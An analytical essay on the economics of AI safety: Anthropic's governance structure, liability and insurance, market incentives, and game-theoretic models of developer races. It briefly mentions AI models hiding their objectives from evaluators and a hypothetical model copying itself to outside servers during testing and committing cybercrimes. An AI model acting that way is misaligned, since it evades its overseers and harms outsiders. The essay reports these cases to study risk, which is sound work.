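Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most of its directors. The company wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust could make sure the company's leaders check future models for catastrophic risks instead of "prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a goal rather than to serve named beneficiaries, as in an ordinary trust. The trustees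 serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence safety spending mainly by choosing directors, who oversee the executives. In October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that they looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees might well replace a dishonest chief executive, but they would need expert help to tell whether the company was testing its models enough.

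In its S-1, Anthropic added a second center of power, the seven co-founders' company. That company holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic warns in the filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, however many shares they buy. Two people quoted in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said the purpose was to help protect the founders from outside shareholders' pressure.

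The special share pays nothing, and the founders can keep it after giving away most of their ordinary stock. Each has pledged to donate 80% of that stock. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic and would own about 2% after the donations. They would then have much less to gain from a higher share price than most founders who control a company, although 2% of Anthropic is still worth a great deal of money.

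The founders' control ends once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days. It can also lapse for a single vote if most of the founders cannot agree, in which case their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. Outside investors could therefore decide a shareholder vote about safety when the founders are divided over it.

The trust's power has no end date, but people have long disagreed about how secure it is. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the certificate of incorporation in force before the S-1 and found no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent, so loops inferred that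 any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz read the S-1 to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. On that reading, the trust is for now a check on the founders only as long as they or the employees accept it.

Anthropic also warns investors about risks from its technology and its principles. Its risk factors are more than four times as long as those in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The company cautions that it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. Nolan reports that it also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their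 contracts. Investors who buy after reading these warnings will find it hard to claim that the company hid how its principles could hurt its business.

However, the filing is a poor guide to how much Anthropic will give up for safety. Mowshowitz thought the company was understating this to sound normal, and concluded from the filing that it would not slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals.

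### Google and Meta

Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. Both companies are ordinary corporations rather than benefit corporations, so their boards have no stated public benefit to balance against returns. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but, as ABC News pointed out, the words had no legal force. Neither company has a trust or nonprofit that chooses directors, so Zuckerberg can replace Meta's whole board, while Anthropic's founders can replace only a minority of theirs.

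Meta shows how much money a controlling founder can forgo. In 2022 its division for virtual reality and related devices lost $13.7 billion. The share price fell by nearly two thirds that year, and some investors publicly asked Zuckerberg to cut back, but they could not force him to. Shareholders could not have stopped him from spending as much on AI safety either, but he was more interested in virtual reality.

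### Pressure from suppliers and staff

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that designs like these solve the wrong problem. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had suggested that founders protect a company's moral commitments with special charter provisions, unequal voting shares or boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of all three. Each weakens shareholders, but the chapter predicts that the two companies will drift toward profit anyway, because they depend on scarce researchers and on large technology companies for money and computing power. It calls such parties "superstakeholders" when they also have a large stake in the company's future profits. They have power without a vote because they can leave or stop supplying what the company needs.

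Anthropic's filing, which came out the year after the chapter, fits this account well. Amazon and Google hold mostly nonvoting shares, so they have little say as shareholders. But Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. It will have to get most of the rest from customers, lenders or new investors over the coming years. A long delay could make all three harder to attract, regardless of who elects the board.

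The argument does not show that drift is inevitable. Its main example is OpenAI's crisis, and the motives there remain unclear. Employees with valuable stock may still push their company toward caution, and suppliers that own part of a developer also lose money if a disaster ruins it.

The best reply to the chapter is that insulated directors can refuse investors' demands without necessarily losing their jobs. If an ordinary developer delayed a model for six months, an investment fund might buy a tenth of its shares and promise to replace the board with people who would release the model. The directors might give in to keep their seats. At Anthropic, the same fund would lose the vote no matter how many other investors it persuaded. Google could withhold money, but it could not vote the directors out. Refusing would still be expensive for the company.

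Anthropic has refused some things to its own detriment, including the Pentagon's terms. This does not prove that the refusals were due to its structure, since its leaders might have refused in an ordinary company and kept their jobs. It would be better evidence if shareholders tried to remove directors over safety spending and the structure stopped them, but this has not happened at any leading developer.

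Directors who can resist investor pressure still need a reason to do so. A benefit charter permits them to protect outsiders at shareholders' expense, and OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety questions, but neither rule sets an amount of safety spending or makes the company pay for the harm it causes. Safety spending therefore depends heavily on the convictions of whoever controls the company. If Anthropic's founders came to believe that moving faster was safer, the share that now protects them from impatient investors would also protect them from investors worried about safety.

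## Which safety work a profit-seeking company would pay for anyway

Leaving rivals aside for now, a developer whose owners care only about profit would still pay for some safety work, because some accidents would drive away customers or lead to fines or damages. But it would have no financial reason to prevent external harm, which is harm it causes to other people and does not pay for. The critics' second premise is that much safety work prevents external harm.

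Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a certain accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost society $20 billion, of which the company would pay $2 billion, so the other $18 billion is external harm. On average, the safeguard saves society 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is four times its price. It saves the company only 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, which is less than its price, so a profit-seeking company would not buy it.

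If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would buy the $50 million safeguard, which would save it $200 million. It would rightly turn down the same safeguard at $300 million, because the safeguard would then cost more than the harm it prevents. Full liability isn't always necessary, since the company would buy the $50 million safeguard once its share of the harm passed $5 billion. Even if its share were $2 billion, it would buy any safeguard that saves society more than ten times the price, so it would spend too little on safety but well above zero.

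A company may pay for only part of the harm it causes because victims can't prove that its model caused their losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that courts would hold developers liable for many of the harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because it is hard to tell which agent was responsible. Governments also absorb some of the cost of a disaster when they send emergency services, compensate victims or rescue an important industry.

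### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

Full liability only works if the company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analysed people and firms that cannot fully pay the damages they owe. Suppose the law makes the company in the example liable for the whole $20 billion, but it owns only $4 billion. It can lose at most $4 billion, so the safeguard saves it $40 million on average and it still declines to buy it. Raising its legal liability to $100 billion would not change that decision. Trout reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect.

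In a bankruptcy, owners lose the company's future profits as well as its present assets. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, showed that this can make a company more careful, even excessively so, if an accident is what would most likely ruin it. If the company is more likely to fail by running out of money, it takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take. A startup that loses billions of dollars a year may well be in that position.

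One remedy is to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how much care a company takes. In the example, an insurer covering the full $20 billion could charge about $200 million less if it saw the safeguard in place, so the company would buy the safeguard. If the insurer can't observe this, the company has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer pays for the accident. Either requirement can also keep companies with few assets out of the business, including some whose work would have been worth the risk.

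Trout asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, while several startups would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask investors for more money. The analysis of Anthropic is already out of date, since a year later the company had more than six times that sum in cash, by Zvi Mowshowitz's figure. But the harm could exceed the $20 billion insurance limit. The catastrophe that Anthropic warns of in its S-1 could even exhaust the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion.

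Trout nevertheless concludes that limited assets are not the main problem. Trout's gut feeling is that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition about two people, but it is a reasonable warning against expecting too much from liability.

### Who gains from the work

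A profit-seeking company pays most readily for safety that its customers notice. Trout gives the example of chatbots that invent facts, which discourages banks and other cautious businesses from using them for important work. A developer that solved this problem would win a lot of business. The same goes for a model that insults a client's customers or gives them bad advice. Profit is reason enough for a developer to fix these faults, as long as buyers can tell which products are safer.

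A profit-seeking company also pays for protection against lawsuits, up to the amount it expects to lose in them. When a model reproduces a copyrighted text, the user may not mind, but the owner of the text can sue. A lawsuit shifts some of the cost of the harm from the victim to the company, which gives the company a reason to prevent it. According to Trout, insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI accidents seen so far, though insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. An insurer that expects to pay for such accidents also has a reason to ask how the developer prevents them.

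A profit-seeking company has less reason to pay for safeguards against rare disasters. Trout imagines a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Most of the victims would be strangers to the developer. A safeguard against this might make no visible difference for ten years, and a customer choosing between two chatbots would have little reason to pay for it. Insurers wouldn't press for it much either, since their policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap the payout on a single claim.

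A developer may even neglect disasters that would be very expensive for the company itself. Trout cites research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and that managers, who tend to stay in a post for only a few years, are bad at preventing accidents that may not happen in that time. In the earlier example, such a manager might refuse a safeguard that cost $10 million, even though it would save the company $20 million on average. Trout thinks optimism is a particular problem in a young industry full of startups, where nobody has yet lived through a catastrophe.

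Trout therefore expects companies to have strong incentives to fix faults that customers notice, but to neglect the risk of disasters that hurt outsiders. Part of the evidence is a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research also included work on biased AI, a more everyday problem, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". This fits Trout's view that researchers see disasters as the neglected part of safety research, but the survey measured what researchers want rather than what companies spend.

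Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, improves both sales and safety. A company that does this work to increase sales also partly protects people who aren't its customers. The amount of protection depends on how much the work that sells products overlaps with the work that prevents catastrophes. The overlap is large if a dangerous model would also annoy customers, but small if the model would behave perfectly for them until someone used it to attack a power grid.

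Safety research also benefits people who don't pay for it, including other developers. If a company spends $100 million discovering a better way to control untrustworthy models, others can read about the method or hire someone who knows it. Trout therefore expects companies to do too little exploratory research. The problem is smaller when a company improves an existing technique for its next product, because it keeps more of the benefit.

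### What clients will pay for

Many developers sell access to their models to other companies that use them in their own products. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled how much safety such a market produces when one provider serves several competing clients. In Tsoy's example, the clients are travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. In the main version of the model, the provider loses nothing directly.

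The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safe. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Next, each agency decides how much safety training to add using its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later steps.

An agency's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where N is the total safety training done by the provider and the agency, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. The number b determines how expensive accidents are, and β determines how fast training reduces them. Each additional unit of training prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the agency stops when more training would cost more than it saves. If the provider has already done that much, the agency adds nothing.

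The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. Those sales raise its own profit, but other agencies' losses offset much of the gain to the industry. In Tsoy's model, a small reduction in an agency's costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to the agency as to the industry. Here m is the number of agencies, and γ runs from 0, when their products are unrelated, to 1, when they are interchangeable. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If β is 1, each agency would then aim for about 50% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

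This is good news for the agencies' customers, but the agencies may still spend less than the public needs. That can happen even if they spend more than would maximize their industry's profit, because that profit does not include all the harm to outsiders. Adding agencies also does not necessarily make the chatbot safer. Each agency then sells less and has less to gain from a given amount of training, so it would choose to do less training on its own.

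The provider may spend less on safety than would be best even for the industry's profit. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the provider can charge more for it, but the provider gets only part of the added value. Suppose extra training costs $60 million and is worth $10 million to each of ten agencies. If the provider can bargain for 40% of that value, it earns only $40 million more in fees, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off jointly paying the full cost, but each of them negotiates alone. When the agencies compete fiercely, however, they can value safety so highly that their fees push the provider's spending above what is best for the industry's profit.

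Holding the provider liable may not improve safety. If the law only moves some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and total safety stays the same. Adding new liability gives everyone a stronger reason to prevent accidents, but also makes the business less profitable. Tsoy finds that safety spending rises if training can prevent most of the added losses, and may fall if it can't.

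Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and considers only smaller errors that become predictably less frequent with more training. For those errors, the model is a good reason to expect profit-seeking companies to spend on safety without being forced. It is no reason to expect them to spend on preventing an attack on a power grid, where most of the victims are not customers of the provider or the agencies.

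### How a company can be too cautious

Delay differs from other safety spending because customers also bear some of its cost. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, began with a single company that does not know whether its new AI system is safe. The company can release it now, test it first and release it later, or never release it. If the system is safe, the company earns a profit B and consumers gain C beyond what they pay. If it is unsafe, a disaster costs society D, of which the company pays L. The company chooses the same timing as someone who cared about everybody would when

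(D − L)/L = C/B

The left side is the uncompensated harm per dollar of the company's liability, and the right side is the consumers' gain per dollar of its profit. A profit-seeking company ignores both uncompensated harm and consumers' gain, but these errors cancel out when the two ratios are equal.

Suppose a company has only one chance to release an AI system and cannot test it first. A safe system would bring the company $1 billion and consumers another $1 billion, while a disaster would cost $20 billion. Release is worthwhile for society if the chance of disaster is below about 9%. A company that would pay only $2 billion of the harm would release the system at any risk below 33%, far above the level that is worthwhile for society. If it had to pay the full $20 billion, it would hold back at any risk above about 5%, so between 5% and 9% it would withhold a system that would make people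 better off on average. With a liability of $10 billion, the company would release the system only when doing so is worthwhile for society.

Full liability led to the right decision on the $50 million safeguard because the company paid the safeguard's whole cost. But when fear of liability makes a company delay a useful product, customers lose too, and the company does not count their loss. For example, a developer might hold back a medical chatbot that would help millions of people because it feared lawsuits over occasional wrong answers. Critics of AI companies rarely mention this possibility, though it follows from the same reasoning as their own argument.

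A company is most likely to be too cautious when it would pay for nearly all the harm and consumers gain much more than it earns. When the potential disaster is very large, the company will probably release too early instead. If it would pay for a tenth of the harm, consumers would have to gain $9 for every dollar of its profit for the release to be timed correctly. If it would pay for a hundredth, they would have to gain $99. Choi and colleagues also show that a rival can cause a premature release even when liability is set at the right level.

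The model also implies that, if the company gives equal weight to both periods, waiting for a test is worthwhile only if the test would catch more than half of unsafe systems. The same is true for society. With a weaker test, it is better to release the system at once or not at all, because release also reveals whether the system is safe, and the model assumes that the company can withdraw an unsafe one after the first disaster without further harm. That assumption is sensible for a faulty chatbot, but it is dangerous if criminals could copy the system's weights and keep using it after the company withdraws it.

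### Whether a legal minimum makes products safer

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed how requiring a minimum level of safety could make a product less safe. Such a requirement is an obvious response if companies spend too little because they don't pay for all the harm. In the paper's model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. The two agree on how to split the revenue, the developer does its safety work, and the specialist then adds more. A safer product earns more revenue, but each further improvement is harder to make than the last.

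In one example, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and each contributes 0.25 to safety, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 with or without help, so the developer does no safety work and still collects half the revenue. The specialist does all the safety work, barely makes a profit and stops at 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, in the worst case by about a quarter.

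A rule for both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 by itself and the specialist must bring the finished product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. Without a regulator, neither company could trust the other to keep an agreement to do this, because each would earn more by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

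Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for the clients' products changes nothing if it is below the level the clients would choose anyway, and a higher one never reduces the provider's spending. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies split the revenue before anyone does any safety work, so a developer that does nothing still gets its share. Tsoy's clients negotiate after the provider has done its work, and they pay less for an AI model that leaves them more to fix.

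Contracts may therefore affect which result is closer to reality. A client that commits for years before seeing the next model is in a weaker position than one that can renegotiate after each release. Both models assume that regulators can enforce the minimum, and neither includes a disaster that mostly hurts outsiders. Still, they give a regulator a reason to set a minimum for the developer's own work as well as its clients' products. Tsoy adds that the provider may leave the market if the minimum is too strict.

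## How a race between developers lowers spending on safety

A company without rivals may spend too little on safety because outsiders bear most of the harm. Competition can push spending even lower, to a level the companies themselves regret. The critics' third premise is that rivals take business from any developer that spends more on safety or waits longer. Economists and AI researchers have modeled what would follow as a race in which finishing first brings an extra reward.

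### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies are racing to build a powerful AI system. The winner gets a prize worth 100 unless it causes a disaster, and the loser gets nothing. Each company chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner causes a disaster 5% of the time, and a fast winner 25%.

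If both companies are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning the prize of 100 and a 95% chance of keeping it after winning, so each earns 47.5 on average. A fast company facing a careful one wins 80% of the time and keeps the prize in 75% of those cases, so it earns 60 on average. Its careful rival wins 20% of the time and keeps the prize in 95% of those cases, so it earns 19. If both are fast, each earns 37.5.

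| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 47.5 each | A earns 19, B earns 60 |
| A is fast | A earns 60, B earns 19 | 37.5 each |

Company A earns more by going fast, whatever B does. If B is careful, A earns 60 by going fast and 47.5 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 37.5 by going fast and 19 by being careful. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and each earns 37.5, instead of the 47.5 each would earn if both were careful. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its own choice alone. Each would pay up to 10 for an agreement that bound both to be careful.

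These calculations leave out harm to outsiders. Suppose a disaster would cost other people 1,000. The race raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 25%, which adds 200 to the expected harm to outsiders, while the two companies together lose only 20. An agreement to be careful would remove this added harm, but only because being careful also benefits both companies.

### Enmity and information

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level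 of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity." When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster, as it was for the loser in the game above. If the winner takes nearly all the business, companies can have high enmity in this sense without disliking each other.

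Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

or the teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If the two teams' enmity fell to 0.5, they would choose full safety. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because ability then matters more than cutting corners.

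Companies could lower their enmity by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added to the model a pledge by every company to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Pledging half would halve the companies' enmity if they valued those causes as highly as their own profits, but would change nothing if they thought the donations no better than a disaster.

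The model's most surprising result is that teams can become more dangerous when they know more. If all capabilities are public, the second-best team can win only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap in capability between them. The leader therefore sets its own safety at the gap divided by e, which is just low enough that the rival has no incentive to do this. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes a 10% risk of disaster, and one that is only 0.1 ahead takes a 90% risk. For two teams with μ at 1, the average gap is a third, so the race ends in disaster two thirds of the time. The figure is half when the teams know nothing, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has no reason to cut its safety so far.

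Developers publish test results for their models and can try out each other's products, so they know roughly how far ahead or behind they are. In this model of the race, the gap of a few months that Amodei sees between American rivals makes the race very dangerous.

However, the effect of information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that the weaker of two states sometimes wins, and compares races in which each side knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. Public information made the race more dangerous only when a small lead almost guaranteed victory. Otherwise it made the race safer on balance, because the two sides often learned that they were far apart and competed less. The paper cites Albert Einstein,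 who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Enmity still lowered safety with luck included, so that result seems to depend less on the original model's assumption.

### More companies, and racing at a loss

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, though not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the same question for companies that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, because each has more rivals to outpace. AGI then tends to arrive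 sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

Once enough companies are racing, each keeps going even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner and that each of two companies would lose 300 in a catastrophe, whether or not it took part. A rival racing alone would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time, so a company that stays out expects to lose 120. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 45%, which adds 15 to its expected loss, but it also gets an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, which is worth 27.5. It therefore joins, expecting to lose 107.5. The rival faces the same choice and stays in too. Both would prefer that nobody built AGI, and neither would race if the other stayed out.

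In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda reasoned that since a catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they joined the race, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some chief executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. But the same behavior would also fit an executive who exaggerates the danger, or one who sincerely thinks a rival would be more reckless. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita added that a company may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because these relieve the pressure to keep up. The two companies in the first game would have welcomed such a rule.

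In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. But when there are few companies, it can also make catastrophe less likely, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Limiting developers' access to chips or other resources, a popular remedy, could therefore make catastrophe more likely in an industry with only a few developers.

Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger but riskier, and the loosest player's choice alone sets the risk for everyone. A player that is stricter than the loosest rival gives up strength without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level.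 The player with the strongest desire to win, relative to its fear of disaster, determines what that level can be. If a small advantage is very likely to decide the contest, all players drop their restrictions completely, even when the prize is tiny compared with the disaster.

Polborn found that one rival is enough to create the danger, and that adding more can reduce it. The benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This equals 0.25 for two players, about 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten, because a slightly stronger technology rarely decides a contest among many. When the prize is small relative to the disaster, the danger is greatest with two players. I would not take this as reassurance about AI, though, because in this model an extra player at the same level of restriction adds no risk of its own, whereas ten AI developers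 could have ten different accidents.

### Releasing before a rival

Developers can also improve safety by delaying release. Choi and colleagues first modeled a single company choosing between releasing a system immediately and testing it first, then added a rival. The two companies' systems may be similar, so if one is unsafe, the other probably is too. A company that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

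Suppose two companies are each developing an AI system that has a 50% chance of being safe. A company with the market to itself would earn $1 billion per period from a safe system and pay $1.2 billion in damages for an unsafe one, so releasing without a test would lose $100 million on average. Waiting one period allows a perfect test, and the two companies' combined profit would be highest if both waited. But if both systems turn out to be safe, a company that released early and alone would later hold, say, 75% of the market instead of 50%, a gain worth $250 million.

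The value of this head start depends on how similar the systems are. If their risks are unrelated, both are safe a quarter of the time, so the head start is worth $62.5 million on average, less than the $100 million loss. If the systems are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe, both are safe half the time. The head start is then worth $125 million on average, so each company releases without testing, whatever the other does. Developers that train similar models in similar ways may therefore have more reason to rush.

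When the risks are unrelated, each company does what it expects its rival to do. If both release early, they share the market and the expected loss, so releasing costs each of them only $50 million, less than the $62.5 million at stake. Both may therefore release, although both would have been better off waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that rivals can hold back together, as long as their models are not too far ahead of safety research.

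Similarity can also cause the opposite error, where companies wait too long to release. When tests are weak, the surest way to find out whether a system is safe is to release it, and a company with a nearly identical system can learn the same thing by watching. Each company then wants the other to go first, and both may wait even when a release would raise their combined profit. Choi and colleagues judge this delay by the companies' profits. If a disaster would cost society an enormous amount, and the two periods matter about equally, the public is better off when both wait, so the delay hurts the companies more than outsiders.

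### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate two reasons why competing developers go too fast. Its model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to put into research on more capable models. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slower research leaves more time to learn about safety before each advance, but also means more months of exposure to dangerous models. In the main scenario, the benefit of the extra learning outweighs the harm of the longer exposure.

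The racing companies put half their computing power into research, get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets one research share for all three companies to maximize their combined payoff. Under the rule, research falls to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a pause. The period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe drops to about 6%. The combined payoff doesn't count effects on consumers or harm to outsiders.

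One reason for the difference is that the companies are competing for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. The other is that a catastrophe would destroy what all three companies have at stake, but each counts only its own loss.

Gan measures both forces by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. The measure of danger is the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from each month. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers this total by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the payoff a month later. A racing company requires a reduction of

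Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the 0.25% monthly cost of waiting, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, Nr is 0.75%, because a company that counts a third of the loss needs three times the reduction. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the contest adds 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

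Gan then removed each force in turn:

| What makes companies hurry | Computing power used for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The contest, and ignoring rivals' losses | 50% | 75% |
| The contest alone | 3.1% | 33% |
| Ignoring rivals' losses alone | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest from the full race eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of extra risk, or 91%. If the companies already count one another's losses, removing the contest eliminates only 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the loss behaves as if the prize were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and ignoring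 rivals' losses becomes the larger cause.

Both forces would disappear if every company immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. The companies would advance together, so none could get ahead. Publication would also correct the neglect of rivals' losses. Suppose there are three companies. One that keeps its findings to itself gets the whole benefit of its earlier arrival but counts only a third of the loss it risks. If all three share their findings, its research brings its own arrival forward by only a third as much. It then counts a third of the benefit as well as a third of the loss, so it chooses the same speed as the common rule would set.

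Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short of this. Companies could publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it doesn't include what criminals might do with the findings.

The figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for research, and then chose the strength of contest that produces that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race this fast, but not whether it is why real companies race. With a contest half as strong, they would use 8% of their computing power for research and take about 29 months. If the chance of catastrophe at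 full speed is below about 12%, the assumed race isn't an equilibrium, however strong the contest. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a probability of 5% to 10%, although a figure for this period at full speed should be higher than a general one.

### What the models take for granted

The result of the game at the start depends heavily on the assumption that a fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time. If the fast company won only 60% of the time, it would earn 45 against a careful rival, less than the 47.5 it could earn by being careful too. A careful company would earn 38 against a fast one, slightly more than the 37.5 it would get by speeding up. Both companies would therefore be careful without any agreement or law. So it matters how much safety slows a company down and how much it loses by being slower.

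In these models, speed and safety generally compete for the same resources. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes safety work as an "alignment tax" that takes computing power and time. Safety work plainly does use both, but the description fits less well when the work also helps sales. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a model by other researchers in which investments in safety and in progress complement each other. A race could increase spending on that kind of safety work.

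Better safety can encourage companies to go faster. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if no company changed its speed. But the racing companies respond by raising the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

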